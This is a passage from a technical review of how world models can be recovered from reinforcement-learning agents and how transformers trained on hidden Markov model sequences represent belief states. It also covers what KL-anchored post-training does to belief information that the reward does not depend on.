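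The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states. If all states look alike and the goals mention only what the agent observes, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the agent's behaviour. The unseen load in the corridor likewise mattered only for goals that depended on it. If the states all look alike but the agent still does well on goals about hidden states, it must have got its knowledge from something other than its observations, such as a training signal that depended on those states.

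A third improvement is to use goals that cover fewer sequences of successes and failures. "At most three successes in ten" covers many, and the agent may achieve any of them. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for a deterministic agent. For example, we might ask the robot to choose between one success and a run of failures. If P is 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. Those two answers place P between 0.276 and 0.318. Comparing longer runs narrows the range further, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original guarantee.

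### Solving the Bellman equation for the dynamics

Many agents store more than a policy. They estimate a value for each action in each state, and an agent trained on several goals has a separate set of values for each goal. In June 2026, Letcher and colleagues showed how to recover the environment's dynamics from these values, using a method they call P-learning.

The values should satisfy the Bellman equation:

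*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *M*(*s′*, *g*), summed over the next states *s′*.

Here *Q* is the value of action *a* for goal *g*, and *M* is the reward for reaching *s′* plus the discounted value of continuing from there. P-learning takes *Q*, the rewards and the policy as given and adjusts the dynamics P until the equation holds, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm takes P as given and adjusts *Q*.

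Each goal supplies one equation. Suppose an action can lead to cells X, Y or Z, for which *M* is 0, 0.5 and 1 under the first goal, and the action's value is 0.5. The action might always lead to Y, or it might lead to X and Z equally often. A second goal, for which *M* is 0, 1 and 0, distinguishes these possibilities. If the action's value for this goal is 0, the action never leads to Y, so it leads to X and Z with probability 0.5 each.

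In matrix form, the equations are *M*P = *Q*, where *M* has a row for each goal and a column for each state. They have a unique solution whenever *M* has full rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many goals as states, and with that many goals, almost any choice of rewards works. Fewer goals are needed if we know which states each action can lead to. With *N* possible next states, *N* − 1 suitable goals are enough, as in the example with three cells and two goals. A deterministic environment generally needs only one goal.

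Letcher and colleagues tested this in FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells. They extracted a model from each agent, trained a new policy inside that model on goals the agent had never seen, and tried the policy in the real grid.

| Variant | Effect of a move | Training goals | New policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | always as intended | 1 | optimal |
| Windy | half the time as intended, otherwise 90° to either side | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
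| Teleporting | as intended, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

Extraction was easier in the first two variants. In the deterministic one, it used the fact that each action has only one result, and the rewards included random noise to avoid ties. In the windy one, it used the fact that a move ends in the same cell or a neighbouring one, which leaves five possibilities, so it needed four goals. The result in the teleporting variant is more surprising, because the theory guarantees success there only with 68 goals.

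The method also worked in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that move continuously. The agent trained on only four goals, each a target position for its fingertip. Its value estimates were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. This may be because the Bellman equation relates each value only to those one step later, so small inconsistencies can add up to a large error in long-run value without distorting the dynamics much.

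Policies trained inside this model were close to optimal on three new kinds of goal, including moving both joints at a set speed. The original agent had never received a reward for speed. But the time the arm takes to reach a position depends on how fast it is already moving, so accurate values for position goals must also depend on its speed.

Some of this accuracy might have come from the extraction itself. It started from a network that predicted almost no change between steps, which is a reasonable first guess for an arm that moves smoothly. More generally, when the equations have several solutions, the basic version of P-learning returns the one closest to its starting guess, so the result depends partly on the guess the researcher chose.

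Letcher and colleagues help to answer this worry by comparing 42 agent architectures, varying the size of the agent's network while keeping the extraction the same. The agents that earned more reward yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The models' accuracy therefore depended on the agent and not only on the extraction.

Letcher and colleagues also trained two agents in MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One agent was trained on positions and the other on speeds. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models, but the shared errors may instead come from the method that produced both models.

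### Varied actions

Variety also matters for systems that learn to predict. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines when a network must recover the environment's true state and dynamics. The networks it studies encode an observation as an internal state and predict the next internal state from the action.

Suppose the next state is *A* times the present state plus *B* times the action, and the training data comes from an agent whose action always equals the state. The data then determines only the sum *A* + *B*. If the sum is 0.7, *A* and *B* could be 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.6 and 0.1. Both versions predict this agent's future perfectly, but they give different predictions for what would happen if it did nothing.

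Zhang and colleagues therefore require the action to vary even when the state is the same. Any random variation is enough in principle, but with only a little, a model can still make large errors on actions the agent rarely takes. If the standard deviation of the random part is a tenth of the action's total standard deviation, a model's squared error on freely chosen actions can be 100 times its squared error on the agent's usual ones. In their experiments, models trained without this variation predicted well for the usual actions but badly for others, and planned badly. MuZero's errors on action sequences it rarely chose fit the same pattern. An agent with many goals provides some of this variation automatically, because different goals call for different actions in the same state.

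A second condition is that the independent parts of the state must be similarly predictable. Each part has some share of its variation that can be predicted one step ahead, and the smallest share must be larger than the square of the largest. For example, shares of 0.8 and 0.7 meet the condition because 0.7 is more than 0.8², or 0.64, but shares of 0.8 and 0.5 don't. If the condition isn't met, a nonlinear function of the most predictable part, such as its square, may be easier to predict than the least predictable part, and the network may encode that function instead. In practice, errors changed gradually as the shares crossed this threshold, so learning doesn't necessarily fail when the condition isn't met.

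When both conditions hold, a perfectly trained network recovers the true state and the average effect of each action, up to a rotation or reflection of the coordinates. The proof assumes that the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and that observations reveal the whole state, so it does not cover hidden information like the load in the corridor.

### Recoverable, but represented inside?

These results show what an outsider can work out from an agent, but they don't establish that the agent has a world model inside it. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term "world model" so loosely that even a policy can count as containing one.

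One worry is that the recovered world model comes from the questioning procedure rather than the agent. Richens and colleagues reply that their procedure is the same for every agent and environment, and that its only input is the policy. A probe, by contrast, is fitted to a particular network using correct answers, so it may learn the answers itself. This is a good reply about where the information comes from. Nothing in the procedure favours a probability of 0.3 over 0.6, so if it returns 0.3, that must come from the agent. But the procedure turns the agent's choices into a table of probabilities, and the agent may never do anything similar.

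An agent could use a lookup table. For the questions about 50 grasps, the table lists "turn right" for every *k* from 0 to 14 and "turn left" from 15 upwards. It also lists directions for getting back to the cup. The number 0.3 isn't in the table, but anyone who reads the table can work it out. A second agent could store P = 0.3 and calculate its answer each time. The two agents make the same choices, so the procedure returns the same result for both.

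The two agents differ in how their behaviour depends on what they store, even if we could call the table an unusual way of writing 0.3, as log-odds are another way of writing a probability. Changing the second agent's 0.3 to 0.6 would shift all its answers about grasping together, along with any other plan that involved the cup, whereas changing one entry in the table would change only one answer. To tell the agents apart, we have to intervene on their internal states.

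Richens and colleagues argue that this kind of evidence may be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone alters its internal state already assumes that it has a causal model. That would be a problem if researchers assumed the result, but they can test it, and may find that the agent's other choices don't change, as they wouldn't for the agent with the table.

The best argument for an internal model is that a lookup table of answers would be too big. Cifuentes shows that the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. No network could store a separate answer for each goal, so an agent that did well on all of them would have to calculate its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are a natural candidate. Letcher and colleagues cite environments where describing the dynamics can take exponentially less space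 than describing the optimal values.

However, the proofs only require an agent to do well on a short list of these goals for each transition, and a table could hold the answers to those. Shortening the list makes the theorem apply to more agents, but it also weakens the case that those agents have an internal model. An agent that learned from a few goals and then did well on many unfamiliar ones would be better evidence of such a model.

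Richens and colleagues also write that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of them. This holds across all the goals, but on any one occasion the activations only have to determine one choice, such as whether 15 or fewer successes are more likely than 16 or more. The rest of the information may be in the weights, so recording the activations during a single task might not reveal it.

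The recovered model isn't necessarily what the agent believes, either. The theorem shows that if an agent does well in the real environment, its choices reveal the real probabilities. If the agent instead does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Both versions assume that the agent is trying to maximise its chance of success. Anyone who inferred the beliefs of the risk-averse agent discussed earlier from its choices, without knowing its objective, would get them wrong.

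An observer can also attribute a model to an agent that has none. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, observe that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They show that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having one. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that older theorems, which assign beliefs to an agent based on its choices, can assign them even to an agent that acts at random.

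Failing to recover a world model from an agent's behaviour is weak evidence that the agent lacks one. The agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, or only ever receive one-step goals. In either case, its behaviour would reveal little about the model, though a probe might find it.

Richens and colleagues hope that these methods will make capable agents safer, because people could extract a model from an agent that understands its environment better than they do and use it to check the agent's plans. But people can use the procedure to learn only about states they can describe in a goal, and it relies on the agent trying to achieve that goal. If they can specify only what a camera would show, the extracted model will cover only what appears in the camera's picture.

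## Transformers trained to predict sequences from hidden Markov models

Researchers can sometimes infer an agent's world model from its choices without learning what the agent stores. With a network that only predicts, they can examine its internal state and compare it with a known answer. They generate sequences from a hidden Markov model, train a transformer to predict each next token, and check whether its activations match an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden states. The transformer never sees these states, and its training objective doesn't refer to them.

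### Why predicting one token can require the whole belief

A predictor that is scored only on the next token might seem to need only that token's probabilities. The zero-one-random process shows why this isn't enough. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and then starts again. Its three hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random bit". An observer who joins at an unknown point in the cycle could have any of these beliefs:

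| Tokens seen | Belief (0, 1, random) | Chance that the next token is 1 | If the next token is 0, chance that a 1 follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0 then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A predictor that kept only the third column would treat these three histories alike. If it then saw a 0, it would make the same forecast for all three, although the correct forecasts are quite different. Training penalises this mistake because it scores predictions at every position. A good predictor therefore has to keep any distinction that could affect its predictions after a later token. Shalizi and Crutchfield arrived at causal states by this reasoning.

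*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) turned this argument into a prediction about neural networks. For recurrent networks, the prediction follows from Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory, because a recurrent network's memory is its only access to earlier inputs. Transformers have other ways to access them, so Shai and colleagues hypothesize only that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position. They expect the beliefs to be about the states of the smallest model that generates the data, which has no duplicate states such as B1 and B2.

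### The Mess3 experiment

Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits a token. Each state has its own favourite, which it emits 85% of the time, and it emits each of the other two 7.5% of the time. An observer who starts with no information would update like this:

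| Tokens seen | Belief in the A state | Belief in the B state | Belief in the C state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point into a smaller triangle towards the A corner, and B and C do the same for their corners. Each further token shrinks the result again, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

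The transformer had four layers and read up to ten tokens. Its residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to, held 64 numbers at each position. After training, Shai and colleagues recorded the last layer's residual stream for every possible input and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that best matched the correct beliefs. The points they recovered formed the predicted fractal.

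A regression with 64 inputs is flexible enough that it might produce the fractal even if the activations didn't encode it. Shuffling the beliefs among the transformer's inputs tested this by keeping the fractal but breaking its link to the activations, and the regression then mapped every point to the middle of the triangle. A regression fitted to only 20% of the unshuffled data still reproduced the fractal on the rest. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training, so it wasn't simply a product of the architecture.

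In Mess3, the chance that the next token is A is about 0.11 + 0.66 × the belief in the A state, and the same holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief, and a network that predicts well must have this information in its last layer. Finding the belief there doesn't show that the network keeps more than it needs for the next token. It is more surprising that a linear map recovers the belief. The network's output step reads logarithms of probabilities from its activations, so a linear map might not have recovered the probabilities themselves.

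Shai and colleagues also say that they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. Testing whether the output depends on them requires an intervention, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) performs one for Mess3 by pushing activations along the probe's plane.

### Beliefs that the next token doesn't reveal

The random-random-XOR process is a better test of whether a network keeps distinctions that don't affect its next-token predictions. The process emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who knows that the first bit of a cycle has just appeared can't use it to predict the second, but must remember it to predict the third. Since an observer may also be unsure where in the cycle the process is, there are 36 possible belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities.

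Shai and colleagues found these beliefs only when they joined the activations from all the layers into one list, and not in the last layer or any other single layer. They measured how far apart each pair of belief states was in the network's representation. The distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the measured distances (R² = 0.95), while the distances between the next-token predictions explained only 31%.

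The loss of information in the last layer makes sense because later positions can use only what the earlier layers computed at previous tokens. The last layer's result at a position affects only the output for that position, so it can discard everything except the next-token probabilities. Joining the activations from several layers into one list gives weaker evidence than a match in one layer would, because the regression has several times as many inputs. It shows that the distinctions survive somewhere in the network, but it doesn't show that they are combined into a single belief in any one place.

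Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves random-random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore does not require a linear code, although training tends to find one. A linear probe could find nothing in the handmade network even though the network predicts perfectly.

A later experiment did find extra distinctions in the last layer. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained transformers on sequences that each came entirely from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings, so the network had to infer which process had produced the sequence. A belief over the six hidden states can vary in five dimensions, while the probabilities of the three tokens can vary in only two.

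A linear map recovered the full beliefs on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985 from the trained network, compared with about 0.45 from an untrained network, which mixes its inputs arbitrarily. The difference shows that a last layer can keep distinctions that its output doesn't need. Ray and colleagues note that the pattern is clearest when the network starts from small weights, so what a network keeps may depend on its initial weights as well as on the data.

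### Beliefs about a hidden cause

In all of these experiments, the networks could have learned separate responses to familiar sequences. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested whether the updating carries over to a case left out of training. The data were triplets of symbols. One symbol showed whether a "parent" was plus or minus, and the other two showed the same for two "children", each of which matched the parent with a fixed probability. The symbols came in random order, and each of three contexts had its own symbols and its own probability of a match (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

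A network that has seen only the children must infer the parent. If the probability of a match is 0.8, the parent is plus with probability 0.8 after one plus child and 0.94 after two. If the two children disagree, their evidence cancels out. In one context, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the network to predict the parent after both children, so it could learn how to combine two children only from the other contexts, which used different symbols.

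The experiment used 45 tiny networks, each with about 4,000 parameters. On the combination left out of training, their error was about ten times the average over all positions, but far below that of a random baseline. The networks' internal representation recorded which way the evidence pointed, and editing it changed the predictions as Bayes' rule implies. A table of memorised sequences would have had no answer for the omitted combination. The result is good evidence that the networks used a shared method for adding up evidence, though the method was less accurate on the combination omitted from training.

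### How attention changes the update

The Bayes filter processes a sequence in order, computing each new belief from the previous one. A transformer processes all positions at once, and its attention layers take a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how this affects the beliefs in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3.

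They propose that attention starts from the long-run frequencies of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each token, as though that token were the only one seen:

P(*s*) + Σₜ [P(*s* | token *t*) − P(*s*)],

where *s* is the current hidden state. In one of their versions of Mess3, the process stays put with probability 0.7 and each state emits its favourite token 60% of the time. A new A raises the belief in the A state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. With each further step the correction shrinks to 55% of its previous size, because the process may have moved on. The results of adding corrections are close to the exact beliefs for short sequences but drift away when a token repeats:

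| Tokens seen | Exact beliefs (A, B, C) | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| A, B | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| A five times | 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |

An ideal observer who has seen four As is already fairly sure of the state, so a fifth adds little, but the sum adds the same amount for every A.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the trained network. The attention weight on a token depended almost entirely on how far back the token was, and it fell with distance at the predicted rate. After the attention layer, the activations formed the fractal that comes from adding corrections, rather than the one formed by true beliefs. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, reshaped this fractal to closely match the true one.

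The theory also predicted that a transformer with a single attention head, the unit that computes one set of attention weights, would fail on some processes. If a process changes state often enough, having been in the A state one step ago is evidence against being there now, so the corrections must alternate between positive and negative. One head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. On these processes, transformers with one head performed worse and represented the beliefs incompletely, and a second head fixed the problem.

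These results partly answer Kalburge and Lengyel's objection that a probe may compute a belief from a stored copy of the inputs, because Piotrowski and colleagues traced each step by which the network itself calculates the belief from the tokens. But the network adds up the tokens' corrections again at every position, whereas the Bayes filter carries its belief forward and updates it.

Longer training may not make the match exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did. The prediction error and the error in the beliefs recovered by a probe both fell steadily. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error fell, then rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network's representation passed close to the true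 beliefs as it approached a nearby code that the network could represent exactly.

### Five beliefs in ten dimensions

A belief over every combination of hidden conditions soon becomes too big for any network. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief can vary in 242 dimensions. But when the processes are independent, the joint belief can be calculated from a separate belief about each one. If one coin has a 0.7 chance of having landed heads and another has a 0.6 chance, the chance that both did is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the other three combinations follow in the same way, so two numbers are enough. A belief about each three-state process also takes two numbers, so five processes take only ten.

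Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which form a transformer learns. They ran five processes side by side: three versions of Mess3 and two of a more general kind that, like Mess3, needs two numbers. They gave each combination of the five outputs its own token, for a total of 432. Nothing in the tokens showed that each one had five parts.

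To compare the two forms, they counted how many dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations. A joint belief would take 135 dimensions and separate beliefs would take 10. The trained network's count levelled off at 11. Its residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint form, but networks four times as wide gave similar results. The five beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular directions, so changing one would barely affect the others.

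Keeping the beliefs separate loses no information as long as each token gives independent evidence about each process. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. A token that is unlikely given the network's beliefs about the first process is then more likely to be noise, so it is also poor evidence about the second. This makes the beliefs correlated, and separate beliefs can't represent the correlation.

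At every noise level, the networks first settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better when the noise was heavy, but stayed near ten when it was light. At least for a time, the networks dropped distinctions that would have improved their predictions.

The form also limits what a linear probe can read. It could read each of the five beliefs from such a network, but not the probability that two of the processes are both in their first state, because that is a product of two probabilities and a linear probe can only compute weighted sums.

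As in the original Mess3 experiment, predicting the next token here requires the full belief about each process. The results of Shai and colleagues are therefore evidence about how networks arrange the information they need for the next token, not about whether they keep more.

### Pretrained language models

Models trained on ordinary text can also predict sequences from hidden Markov models (HMMs), if a prompt contains enough of the sequence. They have to infer both the rules of the process and its current state without any change to their weights. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models of up to 8 billion parameters sequences from 75 HMMs. As the prompts grew towards 4,000 tokens, the predictions generally approached those of an observer who knew the rules from the start.

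Good predictions don't show that the models track beliefs. Dai and colleagues compared the models with several known algorithms. None matched the models in every setting, but three kinds came close. One kind, spectral methods, builds an update rule from the frequencies of short sequences and carries a state forward. The other two predict from a fixed window of recent tokens. Dai and colleagues also found that the representations driving the models' predictions were simple and linear, but differed between types of process. Some of the relevant information could be read from early layers, but later layers bypassed it.

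They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single HMM with three states. It attended mainly to the most recent tokens, and its output weights were almost the same as those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight tokens.

In a process whose past soon stops mattering, such as Mess3, a belief and a good summary of the last few tokens contain nearly the same information. The transformers in the original Mess3 experiment never saw more than ten tokens, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a network that tracks a belief from one that recalculates its predictions from a short window each time. A process in which one early token matters indefinitely would be a harder test.

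Ordinary text is even harder to study, because nobody knows its hidden states or the correct beliefs about them. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief-like shapes in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B without knowing in advance what they would represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Levinson grouped features that pointed in similar directions and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a pyramid, as beliefs over three or four hidden states would. The search found 13 candidate groups. Three groups made by assigning features at random also passed the same screening.

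A triangle can appear even if each feature responds to a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature. Five of the 13 candidates passed for points near the corners or in the interior, and none of the random groups passed for either. In a second test, Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a corner and had another language model judge whether the text that followed fitted that corner's description.

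Only one group did well on both tests. Its corners seemed to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text, and its score of 0.42 in the second test was the highest of all. The evidence is weaker than it sounds:

- One of the random groups scored 0.36, more than all but one of the real ones.
- The judge could rarely recognise text from the second-person corner, even when nobody had altered the model.
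- The group passed the first test only near the corners. In the interior, where a mixed belief should matter most, the best single feature predicted better.

It is also the only group that could have passed both tests, because Levinson never tried to steer the other four that passed the predictive test. The meaning of their corners was too unclear for a judge to score. That only one group passed both tests shows how hard it is to run them on ordinary text, and is weak evidence of how many such shapes the model contains.

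### Streets that do not exist

Some networks predict well without forming a consistent model of what generated their data. As Teoh and colleagues recount, Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 with transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers almost always predicted a legal turn. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained flyovers and streets with impossible orientations.

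Teoh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random routes and six times as many passes through the data. Every top prediction was now a legal turn on routes like those in training, and 97% of the routes that the transformer generated between new pairs of places were valid. When they forced it to make random legal detours three-quarters of the time, the share of valid routes fell to 85%. They also gave it pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. Someone with a map would continue the same way after both, but the transformer did so only 65% of the time.

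These results are consistent with the argument that a perfect predictor needs the full state. That argument concerns a predictor with exactly the right probabilities after every history, while the legal-turn test checks only whether the model's top choice is allowed. Two intersections with the same legal turns can lead to different streets, and a model that confused them would pass the test at both but make a mistake a block later.

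In 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported signs of this kind of confusion in models trained on the board game Othello. The models seemed to group positions by their legal next moves. Two boards can allow the same next moves but have their discs arranged differently, so the legal moves will differ later in the game. Shai and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that belief states would explain why other researchers could decode Othello boards from a transformer, because the board determines how the game can continue. Both claims can be true, since a network may contain enough information to reconstruct the board and still treat different boards alike when it uses that information for a new task.

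### Training a transformer to predict its own next state

A recurrent network must compress its whole past into a fixed-size memory, which somewhat favors encoding histories that lead to the same place in the same way. A transformer can instead use the full history at each prediction. In the taxi task, it never has to replace the list of turns with a record of the current intersection, so two routes to the same intersection can remain distinct.

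Teoh and colleagues propose a change to training called next-latent prediction. They add a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token. This network can't look back at earlier tokens, so the transformer has to put whatever its next state will depend on into its current one. After training, the transformer runs as before, without the small network.

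They prove that if the transformer predicts the next token perfectly and the small network predicts the next state perfectly, the final-layer state is sufficient for predicting all future tokens. One can read the next token's probabilities from the state, update the state for each possible token, read the following token's probabilities, and so on to the end of the sequence. These two assumptions are the conditions for an information state, with the next token in place of the reward.

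The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact state, since a copy of the whole history would also meet both conditions. Any merging of equivalent histories has to come from the limited size of the state and from what is easy to learn. In the taxi task the merging was partial:

| Measure | Next-token training | Predicting eight further tokens | Next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
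| Valid routes with random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Same continuation after two routes to one place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the final state | 160 | 58 | 53 |

Simply training the transformer to predict several tokens ahead also produced most of the gain in handling detours and most of the reduction in dimensions. Only next-latent prediction made the transformer more likely to treat two routes to the same place alike, and a transformer trained that way still failed to do so 29% of the time.

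The method helped more in tasks that require planning. In a number puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the method raised accuracy from 33% to 55% even when the small network looked only one step ahead. When models were trained with the method on children's stories, linear probes on their final state predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better than probes on ordinarily trained models did, so the state held more information about where the story was going.

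Next-latent prediction has so far brought only a small benefit to general language models. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best version with next-latent prediction averaged 59.2% on a set of standard tests, against 58.8% for ordinary training, but it was slightly worse at predicting the next token in text like its training data.

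## What later training on a reward does to a learned belief state

A language model first learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to act in particular ways, such as giving answers that a grader marks as correct. Prediction can require a full belief state, but a reward may depend on only part of it. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* uses a set of artificial worlds to study what happens to the part the reward doesn't depend on.

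### A reward that reads half of the hidden state

In the study's main world, the hidden state consists of a task variable with three classes and a nuisance variable with three conditions. The two variables change independently. Each token combines a noisy sign of the class with one of two nuisance symbols, so there are six tokens, two for each class.

A small transformer first learns to predict these sequences almost as well as possible, and a linear probe can then read the belief state from its activations, as in the Mess3 experiments. In the second stage, a query token sometimes appears, and the model must choose one of the six tokens. It earns a point for choosing either of the two tokens in the true class.

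The expected reward for a token is therefore the believed probability of its class. A reward-null distinction is a difference between two beliefs that leaves every expected reward unchanged, as when they differ about the nuisance variable but agree about the class. The full belief can vary in eight dimensions and the class belief in two, so six dimensions are reward-null. The researchers computed these six from the world's probabilities before training any network.

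Three of these six dimensions affect the probabilities of the next token, and three affect only those of later tokens. Suppose nuisance condition X shows the symbol *x* 95% of the time, Y shows it 5% of the time and Z shows it half the time. An observer who is sure of Z and one who thinks X and Y are equally likely both give *x* a probability of 0.5. If *x* then appears, the first observer gives another *x* a probability of 0.5, but the second gives it 0.81. The study calls a distinction like this one, which affects only later predictions, invisible, and calls a distinction that affects the next prediction visible.

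### Three measurements and three fates

After the second stage, the researchers compare each network with its pretrained version in three ways:

- how well a linear probe recovers the reward-null part of the belief
- how much the model's choice depends on that part
- what share of the variance in the activations that part accounts for.

For the second measurement, which needs no probe, the researchers build twin histories with the same class symbols but different nuisance symbols. An ideal observer has the same class belief after both, so if the model responds differently to them, its choice depends on reward-null information.

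Information is *erased* if the probe can no longer recover it. It is *rerouted* if the probe still recovers it but the choice no longer depends on it. It is *rescaled* if it is still decodable and used but accounts for a smaller share of the variance.

Rescaling can be completely harmless. Let *x* be the activations of a layer, *g* the rest of the network, *f* any probe and *G* an invertible matrix. Replace *x* with *Gx*, and have both *g* and *f* undo the change before they read it:

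*g*(*G*⁻¹*Gx*) = *g*(*x*) and *f*(*G*⁻¹*Gx*) = *f*(*x*).

The outputs and the probe's readings stay the same, but the covariance of the activations changes from Σ to *G*Σ*G*ᵀ. Interchange interventions also give the same results, because swapping part of *x* corresponds to swapping the matching part of *Gx*.

For example, suppose a layer has one activation for the task and one for the nuisance, with equal variance. If we divide the nuisance activation by ten and multiply the weights that read it by ten, its share of the variance falls from 50% to 1% and nothing else changes. The researchers did the same to a trained network, and the share moved by a factor of 20 to 100 while the probe's accuracy and the effect of interventions stayed the same. (Their probes carried no penalty on large weights, which would have changed the result.)

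Ordinary training often has a similar effect. In 172 of the runs, the reward-null share of the variance fell below a tenth of its original value. In 153 of those, the probe still recovered the information at least 90% as well as before.

### What the anchor preserves

Post-training often includes an anchor, which penalises a policy π for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a given history, training then maximises

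Σₐ π(*a*) *q*(*a*) − β Σₐ π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)].

Here *q*(*a*) is the expected reward of action *a*, and β sets the strength of the anchor. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π is from the reference.

To find the best policy, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and sets the derivative for each action to zero:

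*q*(*a*) − β(log[π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(*a*) gives

π\*(*a*) ∝ π_ref(*a*) exp(*q*(*a*)/β).

Dymetman (2026) confirms in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that π\* is the only maximum by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to π\*.

The ratio between two actions is then

π\*(*a*)/π\*(*a′*) = [π_ref(*a*)/π_ref(*a′*)] × exp[(*q*(*a*) − *q*(*a′*))/β].

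If the two actions have equal expected rewards, the last factor is 1 and their odds are the same as in the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this is true however weak the anchor is.

Here is an example with two classes, A and B:

| Token | Expected reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.04 |
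|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The reward moves probability from B to A, but A1 remains four times as likely as A2. That ratio comes from the pretrained model's belief about the nuisance variable. After a twin history that supported the opposite belief, both the pretrained model and the anchored policy would make A2 four times as likely as A1. To match the pretrained model's ratio in both cases, the anchored policy has to keep using the visible part of the nuisance belief, even though the reward doesn't depend on it. It doesn't need the invisible part to make its choice, because the pretrained model's next-token probabilities don't depend on that part.

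The optimum also changes the relative sizes of the preferences in the model's output. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of A1 against B1 rise from 0.4 to 2.4, while those of A1 against A2 stay at 1.4. The nuisance preference is unchanged but is now smaller than the preference for the right class. In the study's main world, the reward-null share of the variance in log-probabilities falls from 0.30 in the reference policy to 0.003 in the optimal policy at β = 0.04.

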